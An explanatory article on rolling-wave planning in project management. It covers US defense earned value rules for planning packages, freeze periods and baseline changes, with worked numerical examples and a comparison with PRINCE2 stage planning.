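# Rolling-wave planning and progressive elaboration in project management

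## What rolling-wave planning is and the terms it uses

In rolling-wave planning, project managers plan the next few months of work in detail and leave later work in large blocks, each with a scope, a span of dates and a budget. As a block approaches, they break it down into tasks. Nobody planning a ten-year shipbuilding program can say what a given crew will do in a particular week of year seven, but the customer still wants a total cost and an end date at the start. Rolling-wave planning is the usual compromise. US defense contracting has unusually exact rules for the practice because contractors report progress against an approved plan and the government often bears much of the risk of rising costs.

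The Project Management Institute (PMI), the professional association that publishes the *PMBOK Guide*, uses a broader term, progressive elaboration, for adding detail over time. In its lexicon of project management terms, PMI (2024) defines this as repeatedly "increasing the level of detail in a project management plan" as the team learns more and its estimates improve. *Progressive Elaboration* (2024), a wiki page for PMI's members, takes a slightly looser definition from an earlier edition of the *PMBOK Guide*, "continuously improving and detailing a plan". Improving a plan could include correcting it, but the lexicon's definition covers only added detail.

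Rolling-wave planning is a kind of progressive elaboration in which planners divide the future into near and far and move the line between them on a regular cycle. Other kinds of progressive elaboration don't require these steps. For example, a team may start with a rough cost estimate and narrow it as the design becomes more definite, or a software team may add detail to the next items on its to-do list.

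Both terms concern how detailed the plan is, not how big the project is. Adding detail to work that the customer has already approved doesn't make the project bigger. PMI calls it scope creep when a team adds work and nobody adjusts the time and money.

*Rolling Wave Planning for Earned Value Management Systems*, by Humphreys & Associates, a consultancy that advises contractors, illustrates the cycle with a production program that starts with nine months of detailed plans. After three months, the manager checks that the plans for the remaining six still hold and plans three new months in detail, which brings the total back to nine. The detailed-planning window, the stretch of future work that has a detailed plan, therefore varies between six and nine months. *Continue EVM until the Program is Complete*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress,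 describes a monthly version in which the planners extend the window back to six months each time.

Adding detail up to a project stage instead of a date is usually called block planning, though official definitions differ slightly. In GAO's *Rolling Wave Planning*, the calendar triggers the next round of planning for a rolling wave, while a project stage triggers it for a block. The Department of Defense's *EVM Definitions* describes rolling-wave planning as continuous and block planning as periodic, with blocks that may run between two dates or two contract milestones. GAO also advises planners to extend the rolling wave to a design review, a test or another major milestone, which is block planning according to its own footnote. GAO's distinction is still more useful because an outsider can check what triggered a round of planning.

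### From whole-program plans to waves

The strict form of the practice developed alongside earned value management (EVM), a method of tracking a project by the budgeted cost of the work done so far. Abba (1997), then a senior program analyst at the Defense Department, recounts the history of EVM in *Earned Value Management*. In the early 1960s the department's contractors compared their actual spending with their planned spending, but the comparison had no objective relation to the work they had done. From 1960 the Navy tried to improve this reporting by adding costs to PERT, the network scheduling method of its Polaris missile program. By 1964 there were more than ten versions of the resulting system, PERT/Cost, each with its own instructions to contractors. In 1963, on the Minuteman missile, the Air Force instead wrote short criteria that a contractor's management system had to meet and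 let the contractor design the system. The Defense Department extended this approach to all the services in 1967, with 35 criteria.

Sources disagree about how much of earned value came from PERT/Cost. Fleming and Koppelman (1994), in *The earned value concept*, trace it to a cost report within PERT/Cost in 1962. PMI's *The value of earned value management*, by a practitioner who had worked with both systems, attributes their overlap in time to coincidence. The history of the planning window is easier to document, but it also has two versions.

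According to Humphreys & Associates, the government at first expected contractors to plan the entire program in detail before it would consider the baseline good. That might be reasonable for a one-year development program, but for a shipbuilding program of 10 or 12 years it was "probably a monumental waste of time", because the program would change several times before it ended, perhaps several times in the first year. Government and industry then agreed that contractors could submit a general plan for the whole program and add detail in increments, as long as the detailed plan always stayed ahead of the work. The name comes from the shape of the budget curve. Contractors had spread the budget for distant work along a straight line, and each round of detailed planning turned another section of the line into a curve, which looked like waves rolling in.

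Abba gives a more complicated account, in which the 1967 criteria did not set how much of the work a contractor had to plan in detail; contractors were meant to plan as much as was practical. Under the department's first implementation guide, issued in 1972, detailed planning "approximately six months in the future" was adequate, with a longer period for production and sometimes a shorter one for development. So if the government ever generally required detailed plans for a whole program, its written guidance had dropped that requirement within about five years of issuing the criteria. Humphreys & Associates give no dates, and they may be describing how particular reviewers behaved.

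Six months then became an unofficial rule. Contractors with six-month windows passed the government's reviews, so reviewers came to expect six months and consultants recommended it to their clients. Abba calls this "regulatory creep". It is a reminder that the long use of a number in planning guidance is weak evidence that somebody worked it out.

Product developers arrived at a less formal version. Githens (2001), in *Manage innovation programs with a rolling wave*, sums it up as "plan a little, do a little". The team sketches the whole program at a high level, plans the first "time bucket" in detail, gets approval for a baseline, does the work and plans the next bucket. The team includes work it expects but cannot yet describe in the plan as a "black box". Githens also treats replanning as a task, with a fixed date and an updated plan as its product. An 18-month program with three-month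 buckets would need six replanning tasks, or about seven with a 20 percent safety margin.

Githens warns against using the technique on what he calls deployment projects, such as construction or the installation of a finished system, where he thinks it may make the work slower and less efficient. Defense practice is less restrictive. Humphreys & Associates recommend rolling waves for production as well as development, with a longer detailed planning window for production. Neither source compares projects that used the technique with projects that didn't, so both positions rest on professional experience. They agree that the less certain the work is, the shorter the period worth planning in detail.

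Rolling-wave planning is now ordinary advice. PMI describes the process guidance in the eighth edition of its *PMBOK® Guide* (November 2025) as non-prescriptive. Project Management Compass' *Inside PMBOK® 8*, a newsletter summary of the guide's schedule domain, reports that a team may find it impossible to write a detailed schedule at the outset, even on a predictive project, which settles scope, time and cost early. A growing number of practitioners therefore prepare the detailed schedule as the project unfolds, and the summary names rolling-wave planning as a well-known technique for doing so. The technique is one option among several for a manager who follows the *PMBOK Guide*, but a defense contractor under earned-value rules has much less freedom.

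### Control accounts, work packages and planning packages

The defense rules depend on a hierarchy with the work breakdown structure at the top. This is a tree that divides everything the project must deliver into smaller and smaller pieces. A ship, for example, might be divided into hull, propulsion and electronics, and the propulsion into engines and shafts. A second tree breaks the contractor's organization into divisions and teams. GAO's *EVM Process* places a control account where a piece of the product in the first tree intersects with the team responsible for it in the second. One manager is responsible for the account's scope, schedule and budget, and the contractor collects actual costs and compares them with the plan at this level.

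Near-term work inside a control account is divided into work packages. A work package is a detailed piece of work with dates, a budget and a way of measuring progress, which the manager has to choose before the work starts. GAO describes work packages as typically four to six weeks long. For a short package, the manager might credit half the budget when the work starts and half when it ends. A longer package may need milestones, each worth a set share of the budget. For some work, progress can be measured physically, such as by the length of cable laid.

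Later work in the same control account goes into planning packages. A planning package has a scope, dates and a budget, but no detailed tasks yet, and the Defense Department does not let a contractor claim progress against it until it is turned into work packages. For work even further in the future, the contractor may not yet know which control account will take it on. That work goes into a summary level planning package, above the control accounts.

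The Defense Department defines the rolling wave as the continuing conversion of summary level planning packages into control accounts, and of planning packages into work packages. Separate rules govern when a contractor must convert a package and require specific approval for changes to the plan during a freeze period, usually the current accounting month and the next one or so.

Although planning packages are coarse, GAO wants each one to trace back to the work breakdown structure and to have logical links to the rest of the schedule. Without those links, nobody could follow the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, through to the end of the program. GAO also advises planners to split up planning packages that lie on or near the critical path or carry a lot of risk. Planning packages have budgets, as work packages do, so the plan includes a total cost from the first day, long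 before it includes all the tasks.

The performance measurement baseline consists of those budgets, spread over time, plus any budget for newly authorized work that the contractor has not yet distributed. Management reserve, which is money for unforeseen work within the contract's scope, stays outside the baseline. GAO bars managers from using it to cover overruns that have already happened. Programs typically set aside 5 to 10 percent as reserve. The baseline and reserve together form the contract budget base. A baseline that exceeds the contract budget base is called an over target baseline and has its own approval procedure.

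### Earned value and the forecast

Take a contract with a baseline of 95 units, which one can read as millions of dollars. If the contractor holds another 5 units in management reserve, the contract budget base is 100. Some way into the work, a progress review has these figures on the table:

| Quantity | Defense abbreviation | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget at completion | BAC | Budget for all the work in the baseline | 95 |
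| Planned value | BCWS (budgeted cost for work scheduled) | Budget for the work due by now | 45 |
| Earned value | BCWP (budgeted cost for work performed) | Budget for the work actually done | 38 |
| Actual cost | ACWP (actual cost of work performed) | Cost of the work actually done | 47.5 |

Under the spend plans of the early 1960s, a manager would have compared the 47.5 units spent with the 45 planned and found the contract slightly overspent. That comparison doesn't show that the 47.5 units paid for only 38 units' worth of planned work.

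PERT/Cost could overstate progress. According to Mosaic Projects' *The Origins and History of Earned Value Management*, it calculated the percentage complete by dividing actual cost by the latest estimate of total cost, and a supervisor estimated the remaining cost. If the supervisor on this contract still believes that the total will be 95, PERT/Cost makes the job 50 percent complete (47.5 divided by 95), while earned value makes it 40 percent (38 divided by 95). The PERT/Cost figure rises with every dollar spent unless the supervisor raises the estimated total. Earned value rises only when the team finishes work, at least where the manager has chosen an objective measure.

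Two subtractions give the variances:

$$\text{Cost variance} = BCWP - ACWP = 38 - 47.5 = -9.5$$

$$\text{Schedule variance} = BCWP - BCWS = 38 - 45 = -7$$

Negative numbers are unfavorable in both cases. The work done so far cost 9.5 units more than its budget, and the team is 7 units' worth of work behind the plan. Because schedule variance is measured in units of budget, a lag of 7 units could mean a week or half a year, depending on which tasks are late and whether they lie on the critical path.

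Dividing instead of subtracting gives two indices, the cost performance index (CPI) and the schedule performance index (SPI):

$$CPI = \frac{BCWP}{ACWP} = \frac{38}{47.5} = 0.8 \qquad SPI = \frac{BCWP}{BCWS} = \frac{38}{45} \approx 0.84$$

Each unit spent on the contract has produced 0.8 units of planned work. The SPI has a known defect in that it equals 1.0 at the end of a project, however late the finish, because the team has then done all the planned work and earned value equals planned value. The Defense Department's definition allows for this by letting an SPI of 1.0 mean either that the work is on plan or that it is complete.

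The estimate at completion (EAC) is the forecast of final cost. In general it equals the money already spent plus the estimated cost of the remaining work. One common way to estimate the remaining work is to assume that it will go exactly as efficiently as the work so far:

$$EAC = ACWP + \frac{BAC - BCWP}{CPI} = 47.5 + \frac{95 - 38}{0.8} = 47.5 + 71.25 = 118.75$$

The remaining work has a budget of 57 units and, at an efficiency of 0.8, will cost 71.25. Since actual cost is earned value divided by the CPI, the formula simplifies to BAC/CPI, the form that Mosaic Projects give, and 95 divided by 0.8 is again 118.75. The forecast overrun is 23.75 units, of which 9.5 have already happened and 14.25 are predicted.

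The final cost could be higher or lower than that prediction. If the team did all the remaining work exactly to budget, the final cost would be 47.5 plus 57, or 104.5. To finish within the original budget of 95, it would have to do 57 units of work with the 47.5 units of money left, an efficiency of 1.2 compared with 0.8 so far. The Defense Department calls this required efficiency the to-complete performance index and recommends comparing it with the CPI to see whether a target is realistic. For the contractor's own monthly forecast, managers estimate the remaining cost package by package, and analysts use statistical formulas to check whether the result is believable.

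Rolling-wave planning makes both kinds of forecast less reliable for later work, which has not yet been planned in detail. Only detailed work can earn value, so the CPI of 0.8 describes the work packages, not the planning packages, where much of the remaining 57 units may sit. The formula applies the efficiency of the near work to later work that may be quite different, such as testing instead of design. A manager who estimates package by package also lacks information, because the later work has no task list yet. Early forecasts for rolling-wave projects are therefore less precise than they look when given to two decimal places.

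The figures are also of little use if the contractor can quietly rewrite the plan. GAO calls a baseline that keeps shifting to match actual spending a "rubber baseline". On this contract, a manager could move 9.5 units of budget from later work into work already finished. Earned value would rise to 47.5, the cost variance would disappear and the CPI would read 1.0. The total budget would still be 95, but the budget for the remaining work would fall from 57 units to 47.5, and the overrun would surface later, when there was less time to respond. Planning packages are probably the easiest place to take the budget from, since they have no detailed tasks to show that the money is missing. Much of the rule-making about freeze periods and approvals makes sense as a defense against this.

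### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence settles whether rolling-wave planning helps. Rule books set out what a contractor must do and who must approve a change, but a requirement doesn't prove that projects go better because of it. Mathematical models show only how far ahead detailed planning is worthwhile under stated assumptions. Records of past estimates show how wrong early figures tend to be, and therefore how useful it is to plan distant work in detail.

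Statistics on defense contracts can show whether performance improved after a contractor replaced its baseline, although most of those contracts were already in trouble. Audits describe how deferred work piled up in individual programs and what managers did about it, but not how common the pattern is. Surveys record what practitioners say they do. Experiments and usage records on AI agents offer some evidence of how carefully people examine a plan before approving it, which matters to anyone who wants to apply rolling-wave rules to an agent's task plan. Whether the rules carry over to agents has to be argued separately.

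## What the rule books require: planning packages, work packages and the freeze period

A US defense contractor that plans in waves is held to two documents. EIA-748 is an industry standard containing a short list of guidelines for earned value management systems. In the *Earned Value Management System Interpretation Guide* (EVMSIG), the Defense Department explains what each guideline means and how its reviewers will apply it. The guidelines are a sentence or two each, so most of the practical rules about packages come from the department's guide.

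### The standard and the interpretation guide

A division of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade association, writes and maintains EIA-748, and the standards body SAE International publishes it. The current version, Revision E, dates from 17 February 2026. According to SAE International's *EIA748E Earned Value Management Systems* (2026), the principles behind it include planning all of a program's work to completion, assigning each piece to a responsible person or organization, and controlling changes to the baseline. Planning packages make it workable to plan all the work on a long program.

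Revision E has 27 guidelines and Revision D had 32. The consultancy's comparison of the two, Humphreys & Associates' *EIA-748 Standard for EVMS Revision E Published*, traces the ones that matter for rolling-wave planning as follows:

| Subject | Revision D | Revision E |
|---|---|---|
| Time-phased baseline, including budget held at a higher level for distant work | 8 | 7 |
| Division of work into work packages and planning packages | 10 | 9, 10 |
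| Package budgets that add up to the control account budget | 11 | 9, 13 |
| Management reserve and undistributed budget | 14 | 12 |
| Replanning within the contract | 29, 32 | 25 |
| Retroactive changes | 30 | 26 |
| Budgets or schedules beyond the contract's limits | 31 | 27 |

In the older version, reproduced on DoD's *Policy and Guidance* web page, Guideline 10 requires contractors to put work into discrete work packages as far as practicable and distant work into "larger planning packages". *EIA748 Rev E* (Ugljesa, Olsen and Rodewald, 2025) presents a draft of the new wording. In that draft, Guideline 9 covers both kinds of package and requires their budgets to add up to the control account's budget. Guideline 25 requires the contractor to document and reconcile any changes from internal replanning. The published wording may differ a little, since Guidelines 5 and 6 swapped places between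 the draft and the final version. Humphreys & Associates consider the requirements generally unchanged.

Neither the older guidelines nor the draft of the new ones mentions a freeze period or a deadline for converting planning packages into work packages. The Defense Department added both when it interpreted the guidelines. Humphreys & Associates' *Planning Ahead for the EIA-748 Standard for EVMS Revision E* (2025) explains that federal regulations refer only to the guidelines, and that each agency decides how to evaluate a contractor against them. A company that adopts EIA-748 voluntarily could follow every guideline without having a freeze period.

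The department issued a new EVMSIG for Revision E, dated 24 June 2026, and reviewers now use that edition. The wording and guideline numbers below come from the 2019 EVMSIG, which interprets the 32 older guidelines. The continuity between the two versions of the standard gives some reason to expect that the guide is similar too. That reason is weaker for the freeze period, because the department can change it without changing the standard, so a contractor should check that rule against the 2026 edition.

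### What a planning package must contain

Every planning package has a scope, dates and a budget in dollars, hours or another measurable unit. Under Guideline 10, DoD also expects the contractor to spread the budget over time based on what it knows about the schedule, separate labor from material and other costs, and enter the package in the program's master schedule.

Scope and budget have to stay together. A package can't have a budget without work assigned to it, or authorized work without a budget. So a manager can't put spare money in a distant package with a vague title, or budget final testing at zero hours to keep the total down.

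The contractor must also tie the budget to the specific work it was meant for, periodically check that it is still valid, and not use it "to perform other scopes of work". The same ban covers summary level planning packages.

The ban helps prevent a rubber baseline. If a manager moves 40 hours of budget from testing to design, the account's total stays correct, but the designers look more efficient than they were and the testers will look less efficient than they are.

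### From planning package to work packages

A work package has to meet more conditions than a planning package. The contractor has to choose a way to measure its progress, assign it to a single part of the organization, and support its budget with project plans. DoD sets no maximum length, but the duration has to be practical for the work, and milestones in a long package have to represent real technical accomplishment.

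The contractor must convert a planning package into work packages "at the earliest practicable point", and always before anyone performs work within its scope. The earliest practicable point is a matter of judgment, but a reviewer can easily check the outer limit by comparing the date someone first charged hours to the work with the date the contractor approved the work packages. Under Guideline 9, the contractor must also formally authorize work before it begins. The contractor should divide summary level planning packages among control accounts at the earliest opportunity.

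The department lets contractors convert planning packages into work packages through rolling waves, block planning or some other continuous process, as long as they explain the process in their system description, the document that sets out their earned-value procedures. Reviewers check whether the description satisfies the guidelines, whether the contractor can demonstrate that it follows the description, and whether the resulting data are reliable.

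Detailed planning usually reveals something the coarse plan missed, and the rules allow for this. Guideline 29 requires a way to reconcile the new scope, schedule and resources in the control account with the previous values. DoD considers this especially important when the account's total value changes. Budget logs and change-control records document the changes, including any transfers from management reserve or undistributed budget. With good logs, a reviewer can trace today's contract budget base back to the original one.

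Once a planning package has been converted into a work package, the contractor must have controls that minimize further changes to its budget, schedule or scope. The contractor may still replan remaining work internally for certain reasons, such as a technical problem that has made the original approach unrealistic, a reorganization of people that would make the work more efficient, or the need for a different manufacturing method. It may not use replanning as a substitute for proper initial planning or to mask legitimate variances.

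### What the freeze period forbids

Work that is about to start, or has started, gets extra protection. DoD requires every contractor to define a freeze period in its system description, during which it may change the baseline only for limited reasons. The department leaves the length to the contractor, and the guidance on suitable lengths belongs with the guidance on planning windows. The 2019 guide gives three examples of permitted changes:

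- **Customer-approved contract actions.** If the government adds work to the contract or removes it, the baseline has to reflect the new agreement.
- **Rate changes.** A contractor might replace a labor rate of $100 an hour with one of $105. A package of 300 hours would then have a budget of $31,500 instead of $30,000, for the same hours of work.
- **Economic price adjustments.** Some contracts have clauses that adjust the price when specified costs, such as the price of a metal, rise or fall.

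All three reasons come from outside the team doing the work, or at least don't result from its performance. A manager who finds that a task will take longer than planned has no such reason. The department introduces the list with "e.g.", so it isn't exhaustive, and a contractor has to define what else qualifies in its own system description.

The stated purpose of the freeze is a stable baseline for measuring performance and what the department calls "forward planning discipline". Suppose a team has 100 hours of work in the baseline for April, and by late March its manager can see that it will complete only 70. Without a freeze, the manager could move 30 hours into May, and April's report would show no schedule variance. With a freeze that covers April, the report shows a variance of −30 hours and the manager has to explain it. A manager who knows this in advance has a reason to plan April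 properly before the freeze begins.

The formal deadline for converting a planning package is the start of work, but the freeze period can make the practical deadline earlier. If detailed planning is likely to change the package's dates or budget, the contractor needs to finish that planning before the package enters the freeze period, which may be a month or more before work starts.

A separate rule covers support work such as program management or a help desk, which practitioners call "level of effort" because it has no output that anyone can sensibly measure. It earns value as time passes, so its earned value always equals its planned value. If the baseline has 50 hours of help-desk support in April and nobody needs any, the account earns 50 hours for work that didn't happen. DoD therefore allows the contractor to replan unneeded support work even in the current period if it has not incurred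 any costs for that work. Otherwise, the contractor may only replan the remainder in future periods.

The guide also lets a contractor remove schedule variances from work in progress during the freeze, under a defined process. The contractor has to adjust planned value to match earned value, never the reverse. If a team has earned 38 units against a plan of 45, the planned figure can become 38, but the team can't claim the other seven units as earned. This allowance is in tension with the same guideline's warning against masking variances. The safeguard is probably that earned value still includes only finished work and that somebody has to document the adjustment.

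Guideline 30 similarly restricts changes to the reported figures for completed work. The contractor may change them only for reasons such as correcting errors, making routine accounting adjustments or reflecting contract changes. Without this rule, a manager who missed the chance to adjust April's plan in March could change the figures reported for April in May.

The rule books can't show how well contractors comply. Compliance may be a problem, because NDIA's list of the top ten issues with the maturity of earned-value systems includes frequent replans, changes to the current period and improper use of management reserve. The list has no counts, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur.

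### One control account through a planning cycle

A control account might have 1,200 hours of work over 12 months. At the start, the manager plans the first 300 hours in work packages, for months 1 to 3. The remaining 900 hours go into three planning packages of 300 hours each, for months 4 to 6, 7 to 9 and 10 to 12. The work packages and planning packages together add up to the account's 1,200 hours, as Guideline 11 requires.

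The contractor's freeze period covers the current month and the next. In month 2, therefore, months 2 and 3 are frozen and month 4 is still open. The manager uses month 2 to plan months 4 to 6 in detail, because month 4 will be frozen once month 3 begins. The team lists its tasks, estimates each one, and arrives at a total of 340 hours, but the planning package has only 300.

The manager could borrow 40 hours from the last planning package, ask for 40 hours of management reserve, or keep the budget at 300 and forecast an overrun. To compare these responses, assume that the work in months 4 to 6 really does take 340 hours and that every other part of the account takes its original 300. The team will then spend 1,240 hours in total, whatever the manager does. Only the budgets and the variances differ:

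| Response | Budget for months 4–6 | Budget for months 10–12 | Account budget | Cost variance after month 6 | Cost variance after month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow from the last package | 340 | 260 | 1,200 | 0 | −40 |
| Draw on reserve | 340 | 300 | 1,240 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep 300, forecast an overrun | 300 | 300 | 1,200 | −40 | −40 |

#### Borrowing from a later package

Borrowing leaves the total budget at 1,200 hours (300 + 340 + 300 + 260), but it violates Guideline 10 because the manager is using the budget for one scope of work to perform another. The overrun doesn't appear in the cost variance until the last three months, when the team does 300 hours of work against a budget of 260.

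An honest forecast would still reveal the overrun. In month 2 the manager could report that the last package has a budget of 260 hours but will need 300, which brings the account's forecast to 1,240 hours against a budget of 1,200. Borrowing hides the overrun completely only if the manager also cuts the forecast for the last package to 260 hours. But it is much easier to be optimistic about work eight months away than about hours the team has already spent.

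In the guide's glossary, DoD defines replanning to include a "reallocation of budget for remaining effort" within the contract's cost and schedule limits, which could seem to permit the transfer. The two passages are consistent if budget may move when the work moves, or when the plan for the later work has really changed. For example, the team might decide to build a test fixture in month 5 instead of month 10, moving 40 hours of work forward along with their budget. Or a new design might make the final tests 40 hours shorter. In either case the manager can document a reason, and the last package still has enough budget for its work. If the only reason is that months 4 to 6 are short of hours, the ban applies.

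#### Drawing on management reserve

Reserve belongs to the contractor's program manager, so the control account manager has to ask for it. The baseline rises by 40 hours and reserve falls by 40, so the contract budget base stays the same and the government doesn't need to approve the transfer. The contractor must record the transfer in its logs and reconcile the account's new total of 1,240 hours with the old 1,200.

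Whether this is allowed depends on why the extra hours are needed. Guideline 14 gives the example of unforeseen work that is within the contract's scope but outside the control account's. For example, if the detailed plan reveals a safety inspection that the contract requires but nobody had assigned to an account, the program manager can add the inspection to this account and cover it with 40 hours from reserve.

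If the tasks are the ones the planners had in mind, and the planners simply underestimated them, the case for using reserve is much weaker. DoD doesn't permit contractors to use reserve to eliminate performance variances. No variance exists before the work starts, but transferring reserve then would have the same effect as eliminating the variance afterwards. A contractor who treated every low estimate as an unforeseen event would also soon run out of reserve for events that really were unforeseen.

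The cause may also be mixed. If the inspection accounts for 25 of the 40 hours and poor estimates for the other 15, the program manager could add 25 hours to the account from reserve. The account would then have a budget of 1,225 hours and a forecast of 1,240.

#### Keeping 300 hours and forecasting an overrun

This response satisfies the rules in every version of the story where the scope hasn't changed. The manager divides the 300 hours among the new work packages and raises the account's estimate at completion to 1,240. The variance at completion, which is the budget minus the forecast, is then

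$$VAC = BAC - EAC = 1{,}200 - 1{,}240 = -40 \text{ hours.}$$

The department expects managers to calculate and analyze this figure at least at the control account level. The program manager therefore learns about the overrun in month 2, two months before the work begins, and has time to act.

It also has the disadvantage that the team starts work with a budget its own manager thinks is too small. And a budget of 300 hours for 340 hours of tasks is hard to reconcile with the guide's expectation that project plans support a work package's budget. The simplest defense is that the baseline records what the contractor agreed to do the work for, while the contractor's current expectations belong in the forecast.

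The overrun also distorts a forecast made by formula. After month 6 the account has earned 600 hours for 640 hours worked, so its CPI is 0.9375 and the BAC/CPI formula gives an estimate of 1,280 hours. The manager's estimate is 1,240. If the later packages are similar to the one that overran, the formula may well prove more accurate, and the 40-hour difference is a good reason to review those packages.

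If the manager learns about the extra 40 hours only in month 4, after work has begun, all of months 4 and 5 is frozen. The guide's examples of permitted changes include neither a transfer from a later package nor a draw on reserve. For hours that fall in those two months, the manager would normally have to leave the budget unchanged and report the overrun.

### Stage planning in PRINCE2

PRINCE2, a project management method that the British government developed, makes a similar compromise but uses a form of block planning. The project manager keeps a coarse plan for the whole project and divides the work into management stages. Near the end of each stage, the manager writes a detailed plan for the next one.

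The larger difference is in who authorizes the work as it proceeds. A US defense contract authorizes the whole scope at the start, and the contractor converts planning packages without asking the customer each time. In PRINCE2, a project board representing the business, the users and the suppliers authorizes one stage at a time, and can stop the project at the end of a stage if the case for continuing has become too weak.

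In the example above, a PRINCE2 manager would take the 340-hour plan to the board at the stage boundary, with an updated plan and forecast for the whole project. The board could approve the 340 hours, ask for a cheaper approach or end the project. Which budget to charge would matter less, because the people who control the money would see the increase and decide on it.

Within a stage, PRINCE2 uses tolerances to limit how far the work may depart from the plan before the manager has to consult the board. With a budget of 300 hours and a tolerance of 10 percent, the manager could continue without asking if the forecast stayed at or below 330 hours. A forecast of 340 would go to the board, which might ask for a new plan for the rest of the stage. A defense contractor's freeze period has no such size threshold. Changing a frozen month's budget by five hours is a baseline change, just as changing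 it by 500 is, although the manager may overrun the budget and report the result.

### Which contracts the rules cover

Since 1 February 2026, US defense contracting officers have followed a class deviation, an instruction to use revised text in place of the published regulation. It comes from the department's acquisition office, under the department's newer name, as the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 34*. Whether a contract falls under the earned-value rules depends mainly on its type and value:

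| Contract or subcontract | Earned-value requirement |
|---|---|
| Cost or incentive, $100 million or more | The contractor needs a system that the responsible federal agency has found to comply with EIA-748 |
| Cost or incentive, $50 million to under $100 million | The contractor's system must comply with EIA-748 |
| Cost or incentive, under $50 million | Optional; officials decide according to risk and record the decision |
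| Firm-fixed-price, any value | Discouraged; officials need a waiver to apply it |
| Primarily for software | Exempt |

The distinction between contract types depends on who pays for overruns. Under a cost contract the government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs, and under an incentive contract the two sides typically share overruns and savings. In both cases the government has a direct interest in early warning of overruns. Under a firm-fixed-price contract the contractor bears the overrun.

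Congress provided for a software exemption in section 827 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024. The deviation now exempts contracts primarily for software, including those on the department's dedicated software acquisition pathway. Because of the word "primarily", the rules presumably still cover a contract for an aircraft that contains a lot of software. In the covering memorandum, the department bases the deviation on two executive orders and a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, and does not mention the 2024 act. The deviation will remain in effect until the department rescinds it or incorporates it into the regulations. Many software teams already plan in short cycles, so the exemption excuses some of the contractors for whom rolling-wave planning is most natural.

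The penalties depend on which guideline a contractor has broken. When a contracting officer finds a material weakness, the contractor has 30 days to respond. If the weakness remains after the final determination, the contractor has 45 days to correct it or submit an acceptable plan for doing so. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War, which still uses the old numbering from 1 to 32, classifies 16 guidelines as high-risk. If a material weakness remains in one of those, the contracting officer must disapprove the whole system, and the government may also withhold payments if the contract has the relevant clause. For the other 16, the officer may decide whether to disapprove the system.

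Guideline 10, which covers planning packages and their conversion, is on the high-risk list, but Guideline 29, which covers reconciliation and most of the detail on the freeze period, is not. The department's 2019 interpretation of Guideline 10 also requires a designated freeze period, so a contractor without one could be in breach of a high-risk guideline. A contractor that has a freeze period but manages it badly may have more room to negotiate.

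## What the rule books require: approving a changed or overrun baseline

If upcoming work planned at 300 hours turns out to need 340, the manager can deal with the problem inside the company. But US defense rules require the customer's approval when the budget or time left on a whole contract is too little to finish the work and the contractor needs a plan that exceeds what the customer agreed to. The rules are lighter for smaller changes, and most of the detailed planning in a rolling wave needs no customer approval.

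### Who approves which change

| Kind of change | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Routine detailing | Planning packages become work packages with the same scope | The contractor |
| Internal replanning | The contractor rearranges remaining work within the contract's budget and dates | The contractor, under its own change-control procedure |
| Customer-directed change | The customer adds, removes or alters work, and the contract budget base changes to match | The contracting officer, who signs for the government |
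| Single point adjustment | The contractor sets accumulated cost or schedule variances to zero at one date | The contractor, with notice to the customer or approval from it (official guides differ) |
| Formal reprogramming | The total budget exceeds the contract budget base, or the baseline schedule runs past the contract's dates | The contractor proposes it and the contracting officer approves it |

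Of these, only a customer-directed change alters the contract budget base. The government sometimes orders such a change before the two sides have agreed on a price, and DoD then expects the contractor to budget for all of the new work at its estimated value. If the government adds work estimated at 10 units to a contract with a budget base of 100, the base rises to 110. The contractor might put 2 units into control accounts for the near-term work and hold the other 8 as undistributed budget until the negotiation ends. If the two sides settle on 9 units, the base becomes 109. The contractor may not use the change to arbitrarily erase existing variances.

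The fullest official account of formal reprogramming is the *Over Target Baseline and Over Target Schedule Guide* (2012) from Performance Assessments and Root Cause Analyses (PARCA), the Defense Department office then in charge of earned-value policy. The guide grew out of a 2003 draft handbook and still seems to be the current edition. Humphreys & Associates' list of defense earned-value documents dates it 5 December 2012.

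### The integrated baseline review

In an integrated baseline review, the customer and the contractor check whether the team can carry out a particular plan, whereas in a compliance review officials check whether the contractor's planning system follows the guidelines. Under the contract clause in use since February 2026, the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War requires an integrated baseline review within 180 days of the contract award, and again within 180 days of a major modification or the exercise of a significant option. The two sides check whether the baseline covers everything in the statement of work, puts the activities in a logical order, provides enough resources and identifies the risks.

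On the 1,200-hour control account described earlier, reviewers checking coverage could find the safety inspection that nobody had assigned. Reviewers checking resources could find that months 4 to 6 need 340 hours instead of 300, but only if the manager had already planned those months in detail. Work still in planning packages has no task list for reviewers to compare with the budget.

A contractor that plans in detail six months ahead could have worked through almost all of its first detailed plans by day 180. The clause doesn't require another joint review each time the contractor plans a new wave, so on a long contract the customer may never formally review most of the detailed plans with the contractor, though it keeps the right to inspect the records.

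### The single point adjustment

Once a contract has accumulated a large variance, the monthly figures may reflect past problems more than current performance. A single point adjustment resets them. The contractor sets planned value equal to earned value to eliminate a schedule variance, or sets both equal to actual cost to eliminate the schedule and cost variances together.

The earlier example had a baseline of 95 units, with 45 planned, 38 earned and 47.5 spent. Resetting only the schedule variance would lower planned value from 45 to 38 and move the 7 units of late work, with their budget, into future months. The cost variance of −9.5 would stay in the reports.

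Resetting both variances is more drastic. It changes all three figures to 47.5, although the team has done no more work. According to DoD's 2019 interpretation guide, the goal of such an adjustment is a new baseline that fits the remaining work within the original baseline's remaining budget. Here that would leave 47.5 units for work that had a budget of 57 and a forecast cost of 71.25. Adding all 5 units of management reserve would bring the budget to only 52.5.

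A manager could produce the same figures with a rubber baseline, by quietly moving 9.5 units from later work into finished work. A single point adjustment, by contrast, is made openly and on a known date. It may still leave the team with a budget it can't meet, so on a contract in this condition it makes sense only as part of a larger change that adds budget.

The official guides differ on how much say the customer has. In 2012 PARCA wrote that the government customer should approve a single point adjustment, and that it might refuse if past performance seemed to be a good predictor of future performance. In 2019 DoD asked only that the contractor notify the contracting officer in advance and make such adjustments sparingly. This may be because PARCA was mainly describing adjustments made during formal reprogramming, which needs approval anyway, while the 2019 passage also covers adjustments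 within the existing budget, but neither document makes that distinction. A contractor planning an adjustment now should check the June 2026 interpretation guide and its own contract.

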